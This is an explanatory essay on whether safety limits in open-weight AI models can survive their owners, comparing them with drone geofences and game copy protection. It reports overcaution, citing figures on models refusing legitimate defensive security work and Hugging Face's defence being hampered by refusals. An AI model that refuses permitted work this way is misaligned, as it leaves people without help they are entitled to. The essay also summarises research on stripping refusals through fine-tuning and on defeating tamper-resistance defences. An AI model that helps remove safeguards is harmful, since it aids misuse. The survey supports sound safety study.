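Hugging Face bans content designed to gain unauthorized access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many others remained. The rule is easy to apply to a model whose description advertises hacking, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model with its safety behavior removed. Such a model will write both malware and crime novels, and its uploader may have mentioned neither, so Hugging Face would have to decide whether the model is "designed" for everything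 it no longer refuses.

CBS News' October headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, names the two main worries. The lack of oversight also makes the harm hard to measure, because the maker has no record of what people ask a model on a private computer. WYSU could offer only anecdotes. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on an American skyscraper. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for software that removes refusals. Neither case shows that a model gave accurate help, or that the person couldn't have found it elsewhere.

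Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, was more worried about encouragement. He described models with their safeguards removed that cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb. A search engine might find the same information, but it wouldn't add praise. Hunter thought this praise could push an isolated person further towards violence.

### Lawful reasons to remove refusals

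Security work is the clearest lawful reason to want fewer refusals. Defenders must study malware and look for weaknesses in their own systems, so their questions look much like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making systems harder to attack, 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, and 22.7 percent of those about assessing weaknesses. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" at 2.72 times the rate of neutral ones, even when the purpose was defensive.

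The models refused more often when told that the work was authorized, perhaps because they treated the explanation as a trick. In the Tech Against Terrorism trial, by contrast, models were much more likely to help with terrorism when the user claimed to be doing research. The two tests used different requests, but they suggest that models are bad at using a stated purpose to tell defenders from attackers. Because defenders can't prove who they are to a model, they may be refused help that attackers can get from a model with its safety behavior removed.

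In July 2026, an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to break into some of Hugging Face's internal data. The company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the company blamed the guardrails of American models for hampering its defence. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need stripped models, because there is no indication that anyone had removed GLM 5.2's safeguards, and a capable model with fewer mistaken refusals was apparently enough.

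Altered models also have more specialized lawful uses. Hunter said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks, and Schwartz mentioned catching criminals. Researchers who want to know how dangerous a model could become have to remove its refusals first, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

Some people object to the refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing them, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. The first argument is persuasive for refusals that reflect a company's taste or fear of bad publicity, such as refusing to write a violent scene in a novel. It is much less persuasive for refusals to give instructions for making a nerve agent,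 which governments also restrict and few people have a lawful use for.

Full removal does not preserve this distinction. A novelist who downloads a stripped model to write that scene also gets one that will help with the nerve agent. But *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), a study of 24 open models motivated by authorized security work, reports that an owner can target refusals in cybersecurity alone. A security company that removes refusals selectively could therefore get the help it needs and keep the refusals about chemical weapons.

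## Can a model's limits be built to survive its owner?

The maker of an open-weight model has to finish protecting it before release. The owner can then study the copy and decide how to attack it and for how long. Researchers have tested several ways to make limits last under these conditions. So far, trained refusals have not lasted, but adding knowledge that a model never learned has been harder than removing its refusals.

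### What would count as success

An owner with enough computers, text and expert help could train a new model from nothing, so a limit only has to make removal more expensive than the alternatives. Suppose an owner wants a particular harmful ability. Let *C*₁ be the cost of getting it from the released model, and *C*₀ the cost of the cheapest alternative, such as a different model or a hired expert. The release makes the harm cheaper only if

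*C*₁ < *C*₀

and it then saves the owner *C*₀ − *C*₁. Raising *C*₁ above *C*₀ achieves nothing more, because the owner will use the alternative.

Removing a model's safeguards and training a new model without them both take computation, data and skilled work. A defence may increase how much of one of these removal takes and leave the others unchanged. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed that no attacker would use a significant fraction of the computation used in the original training, since anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. They also required the model to remain useful, because overwriting its weights with random numbers would make it perfectly tamper-resistant but useless.

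A claim that a safeguard resists removal also has to specify what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this with the rating of safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, so a buyer knows that it doesn't cover longer attacks.

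Most research on models measures training in steps instead of minutes. In one step, the computer processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Steps are a rough unit, because batches can be any size and a step takes more computation on a larger model.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They began with an ordinary safeguard, for example one that suppressed the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Then they repeatedly made a copy of the model, attacked the copy by fine-tuning it, measured how harmful it had become, and adjusted the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights *w* that minimize

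*λ*₁ × average of *H*(attack(*w*)) + *λ*₂ × *D*(*w*)

where *H* measures the harmfulness of the attacked copy, *D* measures the damage to the model's other abilities, and the two *λ*s set their relative importance.

The choice of *H* mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error enormous for the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attack proceeded almost normally. They had more success training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

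The paper first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests with 28 attacks. A later version claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, in tests with 26 attacks.

Qi and colleagues then tested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal numbers for harmful material towards random noise. According to its developers, a model treated with RepNoise still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the developers' own model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. Repeating the attack five times with different random orders was enough to make both defences fail. Other small changes, such as using different training software or rewording the test questions slightly, also reversed the original conclusions.

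An owner can repeat an attack as often as they like and keep the best result, so the average result is a poor measure of how well a defence protects the public. If an attack succeeds one time in five, an owner who tries it ten times has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing every time.

### What happens when the owner keeps going

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found two basic strategies. Most are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn, but are meant to make its general ability collapse as it does.

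The collapse strategy has a short mathematical explanation. Let *g*ₕ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the model worse at harmful answers, and *g*ᵤ the direction that would make it worse at useful ones. An attacker moves the weights a small distance *η* against *g*ₕ. The model's error on useful tasks then changes by about

−*η* × |*g*ₕ| × |*g*ᵤ| × cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the two directions. If the maker has trained the model so that they point in opposite ways, cos *θ* is −1 and the error on useful tasks rises with every step of the attack. But this describes the weights at the moment of release. The directions change as the weights move, and nothing forces them to stay opposed.

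Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by 0.37 on average. On one Llama model at the highest speed, the six defended versions finished at 0.515 to 0.527, and the undefended version at 0.528.

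One defence held on one model. The defended version of a model called Zephyr never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness, but the defence had already made it much less capable. Before the attack, it answered 42.5 percent of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended version. In some other runs the attack damaged the model, which also counts as a success for the defence. One attacked Qwen model answered 25.5 percent correctly, about what guessing would give on questions with four choices. Each run used a single random order of the examples, so Qi and colleagues' warning about chance applies to both the failures and the successes.

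A maker can respond by simulating longer attacks, but these are expensive if every adjustment of the model needs a new one. *PATCHER*, a method described in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reduces the cost by reusing them. It runs one long attack and records the total change in the weights, *d*. Then it trains the model for many steps to minimize

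*p* × *E*(*w* + *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *E*(*w*)

where *E* is the model's error on safe answers and *p* sets how much the attacked version counts. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as released and after somebody has added *d* to its weights.

The developers tested a model with 1.5 billion weights in nine combinations of attack data and test questions. After the attacks, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to between 16 and 71 percent of the questions, compared with 25 to 76 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER's rate was lower in all nine combinations, and the largest difference was 18 percent compared with 56 percent. The TAR version did worse than ordinary safety training, at 72 to 97 percent.

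The mathematics behind PATCHER also shows why simulating longer attacks can't guarantee that a model's limits will last. Under its assumptions, the bound on the error in the defender's training grows with *T*ₒ − *T*ₘ, where *T*ₘ is the number of attack steps the maker simulated and *T*ₒ is the number the owner takes. The maker has to choose *T*ₘ before the release, and the owner can always choose a larger *T*ₒ afterwards.

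### Making further training slow

Another approach makes a model's weights hard to train without changing its answers. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, SpecDef, and proved that it has a limit.

The largest safe step in training depends on how sharply the model's error curves. Suppose the error has a steep direction with curvature *L* and a gentle one with curvature *m*. A step size above 2/*L* makes the error grow in the steep direction. With a safe step size of 1/*L*, each step covers only a fraction *m*/*L* of the remaining distance in the gentle direction. The number of steps therefore grows in proportion to *L*/*m*, so a maker who raises *L* ten-thousandfold makes this part of the training take ten thousand times as long. If *L* is high enough, the changes become so small that the computer rounds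 them away.

SpecDef raises the curvature without changing what the model does. In a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, the output for an input *x* is *b* × *a* × *x*. The maker can multiply *a* by a large number *α* and divide *b* by it:

(*b*/*α*) × (*αa*) × *x* = *b* × *a* × *x*

The output stays the same, but a small change to the second weight now alters the output *α* times as much. A real model has large tables of weights instead of two numbers, and SpecDef adds layers to cancel the multiplication. On a model with 20 billion weights, treating ten layers takes less than 15 seconds.

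Rosati and colleagues tried this on a Llama model after another method had suppressed its knowledge of dangerous biology. With *α* at 10,000, attempts to retrain the knowledge broke the model within about ten steps at every training speed they tested. Protecting refusals just as reliably required an *α* of one million. Scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point, even with an *α* of one billion.

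An owner who understands the method can undo it, though, by converting the model into a larger one that gives the same answers. Making the model about *k* times as large reduces the multiplier from *α* to

*α*^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 3, for example, a multiplier of one million falls to 100. In tests on a small model, undoing multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million required about 4, 6 and 10 times as many weights. So when the maker raised the multiplier a hundredfold, the owner needed a model only two and a half times larger. Even at the highest multiplier, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

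The proof also applies to any other defence that slows training by raising the curvature, because under standard assumptions about how language models are built, changing the tables of weights is the only way to raise it without bound. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can't provide security against a capable attacker but can still help prevent the accidental loss of refusals. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and many people choose open-weight models because they can fine-tune them.

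### TamperBench

Developers usually test their own defences, choosing their own attacks and measurements, so the results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, put 21 models through the same nine kinds of tampering and defeated every model's safeguards. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

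For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that condition, the results could mislead. An unrestricted attack reduced one Qwen model's score on that test from 59 to 18 percent, so its willingness to answer harmful questions would have been of little use to anyone.

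They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The table gives the scores for six of them.

| Model | Worst score after tampering |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
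| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |

CRL trains a model to keep its internal patterns for harmful requests separate from those for harmless ones. It hardly helped against deliberate attacks, but it lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR has the best score in the table, but before any attack its model got only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

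Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models, with similar results. The best result against deliberate attacks came from TAR, which lowered the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Larger models were not better protected either. In smaller trials, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 under an attack that had produced a score of 0.83 in a related model with 8 billion weights.

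The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and 2 percent harmful examples, a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be valuable to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company can set those limits, but the owner of an open-weight model can train it without them.

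A smaller comparison, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measures the whole course of an attack instead of its end. At regular intervals it multiplies a model's safety, meaning the share of questions on dangerous biology that it gets wrong, by its general ability, and combines the results into one number:

∫ safety(*t*) × ability(*t*) d*t*

A model that resists for 400 of 500 steps gets more credit than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Among 11 models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 model came fifth with 0.316. Of the three defended models, one scored slightly higher than the Llama model, at 0.321, and one scored lower, at 0.297. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between 0.321 and 0.316 is probably due to chance.

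TAR came last, with 0.145. It got 92 percent of the biology questions wrong over the course of the attack, while random guessing would get about 75 percent wrong. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which is the fault that Hossain and colleagues noticed.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that current defences against harmful fine-tuning also fail against simple attacks.

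Phi-3-Mini came first without any special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that the reason may be its training data, which was mostly high-quality synthetic text. They didn't test this explanation, but other researchers had already shown that the choice of training text can make a model harder to misuse.

### Deep Ignorance

TAR, SpecDef and the defences in TamperBench all start with a model that has already learned dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed such material from the data before training. To study the method safely, they worked with biology that is relevant to biological weapons but not itself hazardous.

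The researchers first used a language model to list terms that suggested an unwanted subject, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent had fewer and went straight into the training set. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, classified the rest by whether they were actually about the unwanted subjects. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

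O'Brien and colleagues used this system to train several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered one, they skipped the second check and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total. For another, they applied the second check in the last part of training, which kept more of the harmless science in the data.

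WMDP-Bio, the standard test of what the models knew, has four options for each question, and somebody who knows no biology can score 46 percent by always picking the longest. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

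The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than any of the earlier studies they compared had used. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring back any of the dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal patterns for harmful subjects.

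Rosati and colleagues later got a much less favourable result. At the highest training speed they used, the strictly filtered model passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps. The other earlier defences in the same test lasted 20 to 66 steps, so filtering still lasted two to six times as long, instead of more than ten. At a third of that speed, the filtered model reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. Some of the disagreement may come from the test, if the model was learning to pick likely answers as well as learning biology. The comparison is also imperfect because the other defences protected a different model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

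Even 10,000 steps takes little computation. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the amount used in the original training, and took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

They expect data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for information about real weapons. Somebody who wanted to teach a model to help with an actual weapon would have to find or write accurate text about it, and might need an expert to tell good text from bad. This raises *C*₁ even if computers get cheaper, at least until somebody shares such a collection or the retrained model.

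### When the missing information comes from outside

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. An owner could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of papers and get back much of what the filter had removed.

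O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less when a person can find the information by searching. That is true of looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring if the person struggles to understand and combine ten technical papers, which language models do well.

Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, which filtering alone did not do. Combining the two also gave the best results against several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

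The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added these versions to the training text. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

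### Why absent knowledge is harder to restore

Refusals are easy to remove because safety training leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, and a model trained to comply with some harmful requests will usually comply with others.

Learning one fact doesn't teach a model others in this way. A model that learns how one virus enters a cell has not learned how to grow another in a laboratory. If the original training left out a thousand separate facts, the owner's training text has to include them or give the model enough to work them out. The amount of text needed therefore depends on how much is missing, whereas the amount needed to remove a refusal hardly depends on how much the model knows.

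Filtering the training data works only for harms that require precise knowledge from a small part of it. Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest candidates. Insults, threats and encouragement to violence are poor ones, because a model can put them together from ordinary language without special information. O'Brien and colleagues use the same distinction, between knowledge and propensities, to explain some conflicting results. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with toxic language to recognize and refuse it.

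Hacking is probably a poor candidate too. Much of the knowledge it requires is also needed to write and repair software, so a filter strict enough to remove hacking knowledge would also make the model worse at that work. Even in biology, a strictly filtered model would be less helpful to lawful users, such as vaccine researchers, on the subjects it was meant to avoid.

It is also uncertain how well filtering works in stronger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology it is allowed to learn. Filtering also can't repair a model that is already public, and the maker has to decide on it before the most expensive stage of training. It does little to protect the public if a comparable unfiltered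 model can be downloaded, because *C*₀ is then already low.

### Weights that stay encrypted

All these defences give the owner readable weights. A maker could instead publish the weights in encrypted form and let them run only inside protected hardware. Rosati and colleagues mention this kind of solution as future work that might offer real security guarantees.

Some processors have a sealed area that the rest of the computer can't read. When the owner starts the model, the sealed area computes a hash of the software it is about to run and signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The model maker's server then checks the signature and the hash. DJI's signed firmware works the other way around, with the drone checking DJI's signature. If the software is the approved version, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the sealed area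 can open. The owner can then send requests to the model and read its answers, but the unencrypted weights never leave the chip.

This would stop an owner from fine-tuning the model or editing its weights with ordinary tools, because the encrypted file can't be read without the key. It would also protect a filter on requests and answers if the filter was part of the approved software, because removing it would change the hash and the server would not send the key.

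The protection would depend on how well the chip resists tampering. The owner has unsupervised access to the chip, which is the situation Anderson and Kuhn warned about. The reward for breaking in would be unusually large, because a person who extracts the weights from a single chip has an ordinary file to copy, and everyone who receives it can run the model without the chip. The maker could stop sending keys to that type of chip, but could not get the file back.

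Some attacks don't require the weights. Jailbreaks would still be possible, and the maker could not watch for them if the machine sent no records back. A user could also collect many answers and train another model on them, though this would copy only the kinds of answers the protected model gives.

Functional encryption would base security on mathematics instead of on the sealed chip. In principle, it lets the holder of a special key compute one permitted function of encrypted data, here the model's answer to a request, and learn nothing else about the data. Rosati and colleagues list this too as a topic for research, not as a working defence for language models.

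A model protected in either way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, even if anyone could download the file. The person who has it could not read or change the weights, or study how they produce an answer. With protected hardware, the model would run only on chips that its maker accepts, and the maker could stop supplying keys for new machines. That person would own the computer but would be only a user of the model. A hospital might still like the arrangement because its patients' records would stay in the building. A researcher looking for hidden flaws in the model would need the maker's permission, as with a closed model today.

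The maker could give back some of this freedom by approving software that fine-tunes the model inside the sealed area and tests the result for harmful answers before letting it run. A law firm could then adapt the model to its contracts but couldn't remove the refusals, provided the test was good enough to detect weakened ones.

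## Whom does a removable limit still stop?

A determined owner can remove almost any limit from a drone or an open-weight model. But many people who run into a limit have never thought of removing it, and others use a product that somebody else controls. The value of a removable limit depends on how many such people there are and how much harm they would do without it.

### Owners who don't know the rule

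A hard limit keeps an owner from accidentally breaking a rule she doesn't know. Surveys suggest that there are many such owners, though how many varies a lot from rule to rule. The CAA's *Drone Awareness Tracker* (2024), a survey of 500 drone users by Britain's aviation regulator, found that 76 percent knew that the ban on flying near airports is law for drones of every size, while another 16 percent thought it was law only for drones over 250 grams. Only 20 percent could name the 400-foot height limit without seeing a list of possible answers.

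By these figures, a built-in limit at the legal height might correct more mistakes than an airport zone. But a pilot can know about the airport ban and not realize that it covers the field he is standing in. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Ireland Looks Up as Awareness of Drone Rules Rises* (2026) reports a poll in which over 90 percent of the public were at least somewhat aware of restrictions near airports. The regulator was still concerned that some new pilots did not know their responsibilities.

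The British survey also gives a rough idea of how common ignorance is compared with defiance. About half of the drone users had not registered with the regulator. Of these, 45 percent said they didn't think they had to, and only 7 percent said they didn't want to. Some of the 45 percent may have been right, since the rule didn't cover toys. People may also find ignorance easier to admit than defiance.

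When one owner removes the limits from his drone, an unaware owner's drone still has them. She loses their protection only if she ends up with an altered product, for example by buying a second-hand drone from someone who has removed the limits, or by building a service on a model that lost its refusals during fine-tuning. She would then have no reason to suspect that the protection was missing.

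### Owners who know and don't much care

Casual rule-breakers are also common. RNZ's *Half of recreational drone users ignore rules* describes a survey of 1,460 pilots by Airways New Zealand, which runs the country's air traffic control. In the survey, 51 percent of recreational pilots said they always complied fully with the rules, compared with 72 percent of commercial operators. The true figures are probably lower, because pilots who don't know a rule can't report breaking it. RNZ (2020) earlier reported that one in five drone flights in New Zealand took place in restricted airspace without permission.

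The strength of a limit matters most for casual owners. In Tampa, a message that pilots could dismiss seemed to stop few of them, while requiring a verified account seemed to stop many. Casual owners weigh the picture they want against the trouble of getting it, so they are more likely to remove a limit when removal is easier. When other people remove a limit and share the results, they therefore weaken it for casual owners too.

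### People who use a product without controlling it

An employee who flies a company drone usually has it for a few hours and controls it from a tablet that the company set up. The company wants the limits to work because it will be held responsible for a bad flight. It can keep the passwords from the employee, inspect the drone and dismiss anyone who tampers with it. A removal tool on the internet weakens this protection only if the employee can use it unnoticed.

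Customers have even less control. If a bank runs an open-weight model as a chatbot, its customers can try jailbreaks, but they can't change the weights. Removing the refusals from another copy of the model doesn't affect the bank's copy, so its refusals still protect the bank from embarrassing answers. A customer who wants such an answer can use the other copy instead.

Parents can install a model that refuses to discuss drugs or weapons, but a child who can install software may find another model whose limits someone has removed. This weakens the protection unless the parents also control what the computer can download.

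An onboard limit hinders a thief least, since he can take his time running a removal tool on a stolen drone. It may still stop a thief who wants to fly the drone that afternoon and has never heard of such tools. Built-in limits are less likely to stop someone who steals an AI model's weights, because a thief able to copy them from a company's servers probably also has the skill to remove the limits by fine-tuning.

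Limits can also protect against mistakes. A geofence can stop a drone when its pilot has misread a map, and safety training can keep a model from giving dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question. An owner who removes the limit loses this protection for himself and anyone near his drone, but everyone else's drones and models keep it. Limits can work incorrectly too, as some drone pilots have found during flight.

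### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that owners of some product make 1,000 attempts to do something forbidden. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of owner | Attempts | Share stopped | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Casual | 95 | 60% | 57 |
| Determined | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 91% | 912 |

If every attempt would do the same harm, the limit prevents 91 percent of the harm. Now let a determined attempt do *H* times as much harm as any other. The total harm without a limit is 995 + 5*H*, and the limit still prevents 912 units of it, so

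share of harm prevented = 912 / (995 + 5*H*)

The share is 87 percent when *H* is 10, half when *H* is about 166, and about 15 percent (912 / 5,995) when *H* is 1,000. At that last value, the five determined owners cause 98 percent of the harm that the limit doesn't prevent.

The limit prevents the same 912 units in every case, so a low percentage is a poor reason to remove a limit that has few drawbacks. But if the remaining 5,083 units are unacceptable, the limit isn't enough, and something else has to prevent them.

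Airspace intrusions are closer to the cases with a low *H*. A drone that hits an airliner by accident can do as much damage as one that hits it on purpose, and the drone pilot who struck the firefighting plane over Los Angeles hadn't meant to hit anything. A malicious pilot is still more dangerous, since he can aim and try again. But ordinary mistakes can also be very serious, so it matters a lot to stop the many people who make them.

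Catastrophic misuse of a model, such as help with a biological weapon, is at the other extreme. Someone who asks about a dangerous virus out of curiosity will probably read the answer and do nothing. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to be willing to find materials, work for a long time and accept the danger, so a model's refusal is unlikely to make them give up. An *H* of 1,000 may be much too low here. Scams and harassment fall in between, because people with little patience can do real harm with a few convincing messages.

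### When one removal serves everybody

So far the example assumes that all owners have to remove the limit themselves. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers explained why this assumption often fails. They used "darknet" for any way of sharing digital content, from internet file-sharing to friends copying each other's CDs.

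Their argument assumes that some fraction of users will get a widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if this is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them. So an ordinary music fan doesn't need to defeat the copy protection on a song, because one expert can do it once and everyone else can copy the result. The engineers described a protection system as weak against "break-once, break everywhere" if knowledge from one break lets people defeat it elsewhere. Their main example was the protection on DVDs. The code for defeating it spread on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although American law in principle criminalized such tools.

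Biddle and colleagues thought that even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, but that even sophisticated protection would fail if everyone could get everything instantly. The strength of the protection may therefore matter less than whether people can search a single worldwide index of copies with the protection removed.

The Russian group behind the "1001" firmware kept it inside a network of service centres, so it did little for civilian pilots. In contrast, thousands of AI models with their limits removed are available on a searchable public site. Taking them down would make sharing less efficient, as happened when legal threats closed the early websites that offered free music. But Biddle and colleagues expected popular items to spread quickly even without a central index, because a few enthusiasts belong to several groups and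 pass things between them. By that reasoning, takedowns would work better against obscure stripped models than against famous ones.

File size was another obstacle in 2002. Music was easy to download over the connections of the time, but films were so large that only very determined or price-sensitive people downloaded them. Size also limits who uses the largest open-weight models now, mainly because few people have the hardware to run them.

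Later evidence comes from Denuvo, copy protection software that many video game publishers use to check that a copy of a game is legitimate. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that the first version lasted about a month in 2014 before someone broke it, and a later one about a year and a half. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were actively removing Denuvo, and most protected games stayed protected.

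In December 2025, a group published a general method with documentation. Other people applied it to more games, and within months pirates had one major title within an hour of its release. TechSpot reported that dozens of games were losing their protection each day and that players had a mostly user-friendly guide. People without the original skill could now use the method, though the number who had that skill may have changed very little.

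The makers of such tools are easier to discourage than their users. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported in September that Denuvo had sued one of the two long-standing specialists, known only as voices38. The hacker replied that everything would "continue as normal". Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) said that a group using the newer method had reportedly shut down after a member cited concern about legal action. The shutdown can slow new releases, but it doesn't restore the protection on copies that people already have.

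In the invented example, if a shared tool lowered the share of casual attempts stopped from 60 percent to 10 percent, the limit would stop 9.5 of the 95 casual attempts instead of 57. The table shows the effect under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Harm prevented before sharing | Harm prevented after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts equally harmful | 91% | 86% |
| Determined attempts 1,000 times as harmful | 15% | 14% |
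| The same, and 5 of the 95 casual attempts are also 1,000 times as harmful | 36% | 12% |
| All equally harmful, but 300 unaware, 695 casual and 5 determined | 70% | 35% |

Sharing removal tools makes little difference in the first two cases, because most of what the limit prevents would be done by unaware owners, who don't look for tools. It matters much more in the third, where five people would do great harm but won't put in the work to remove a limit themselves. The limit stops an average of three of them before tools are shared and 0.5 afterwards.

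The third case is probably the most important one for models. How much refusals do to prevent catastrophic misuse depends on how many dangerous people lack the skill or patience to remove them, and nobody has counted these people. If there are any, a published model with its refusals already removed helps them far more than it helps an expert, who could have removed the refusals anyway.

### Why drone owners modify their aircraft

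The example also treats all determined owners as dangerous, which the evidence on drones contradicts. If only one of the five determined owners meant serious harm and the other four were like everybody else, the limit would prevent 912 of 1,999 units, or 46 percent instead of 15 percent.

Some owners modify their drones because they think the limits are unsafe. In Drone U's *Why Safe Pilots Hack Their Drones* (2020), Paul Aitken, who runs a company that trains drone pilots, described a job in southern Colorado. Partway through a flight, the app reported that the drone was in a temporarily restricted area and began to land it. Aitken could not stop the descent, and the drone came down in tall grass. The actual restriction covered a wildfire about 45 miles away. Aitken blamed faulty data and said the same thing could happen over a crowded event.

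This is a single account by someone with an interest in the matter, because his company's members got a discount from a removal service that the article recommended. Still, a drone that lands itself in the wrong place is a real hazard, and a licensed pilot who has checked the airspace has a decent argument for overruling it. But Aitken wrote that the modification also kept the drone from connecting to the internet, so it would no longer receive correct restrictions either. He told pilots to check the airspace themselves before every take-off.

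Owners also modify drones for reasons unrelated to forbidden airspace. Drone U had earlier shown owners how to turn on a flight mode that experienced pilots wanted for smoother video and that DJI had left out of a consumer model. DJI later added the mode to a business version of one of its drones because so many pilots asked for it.

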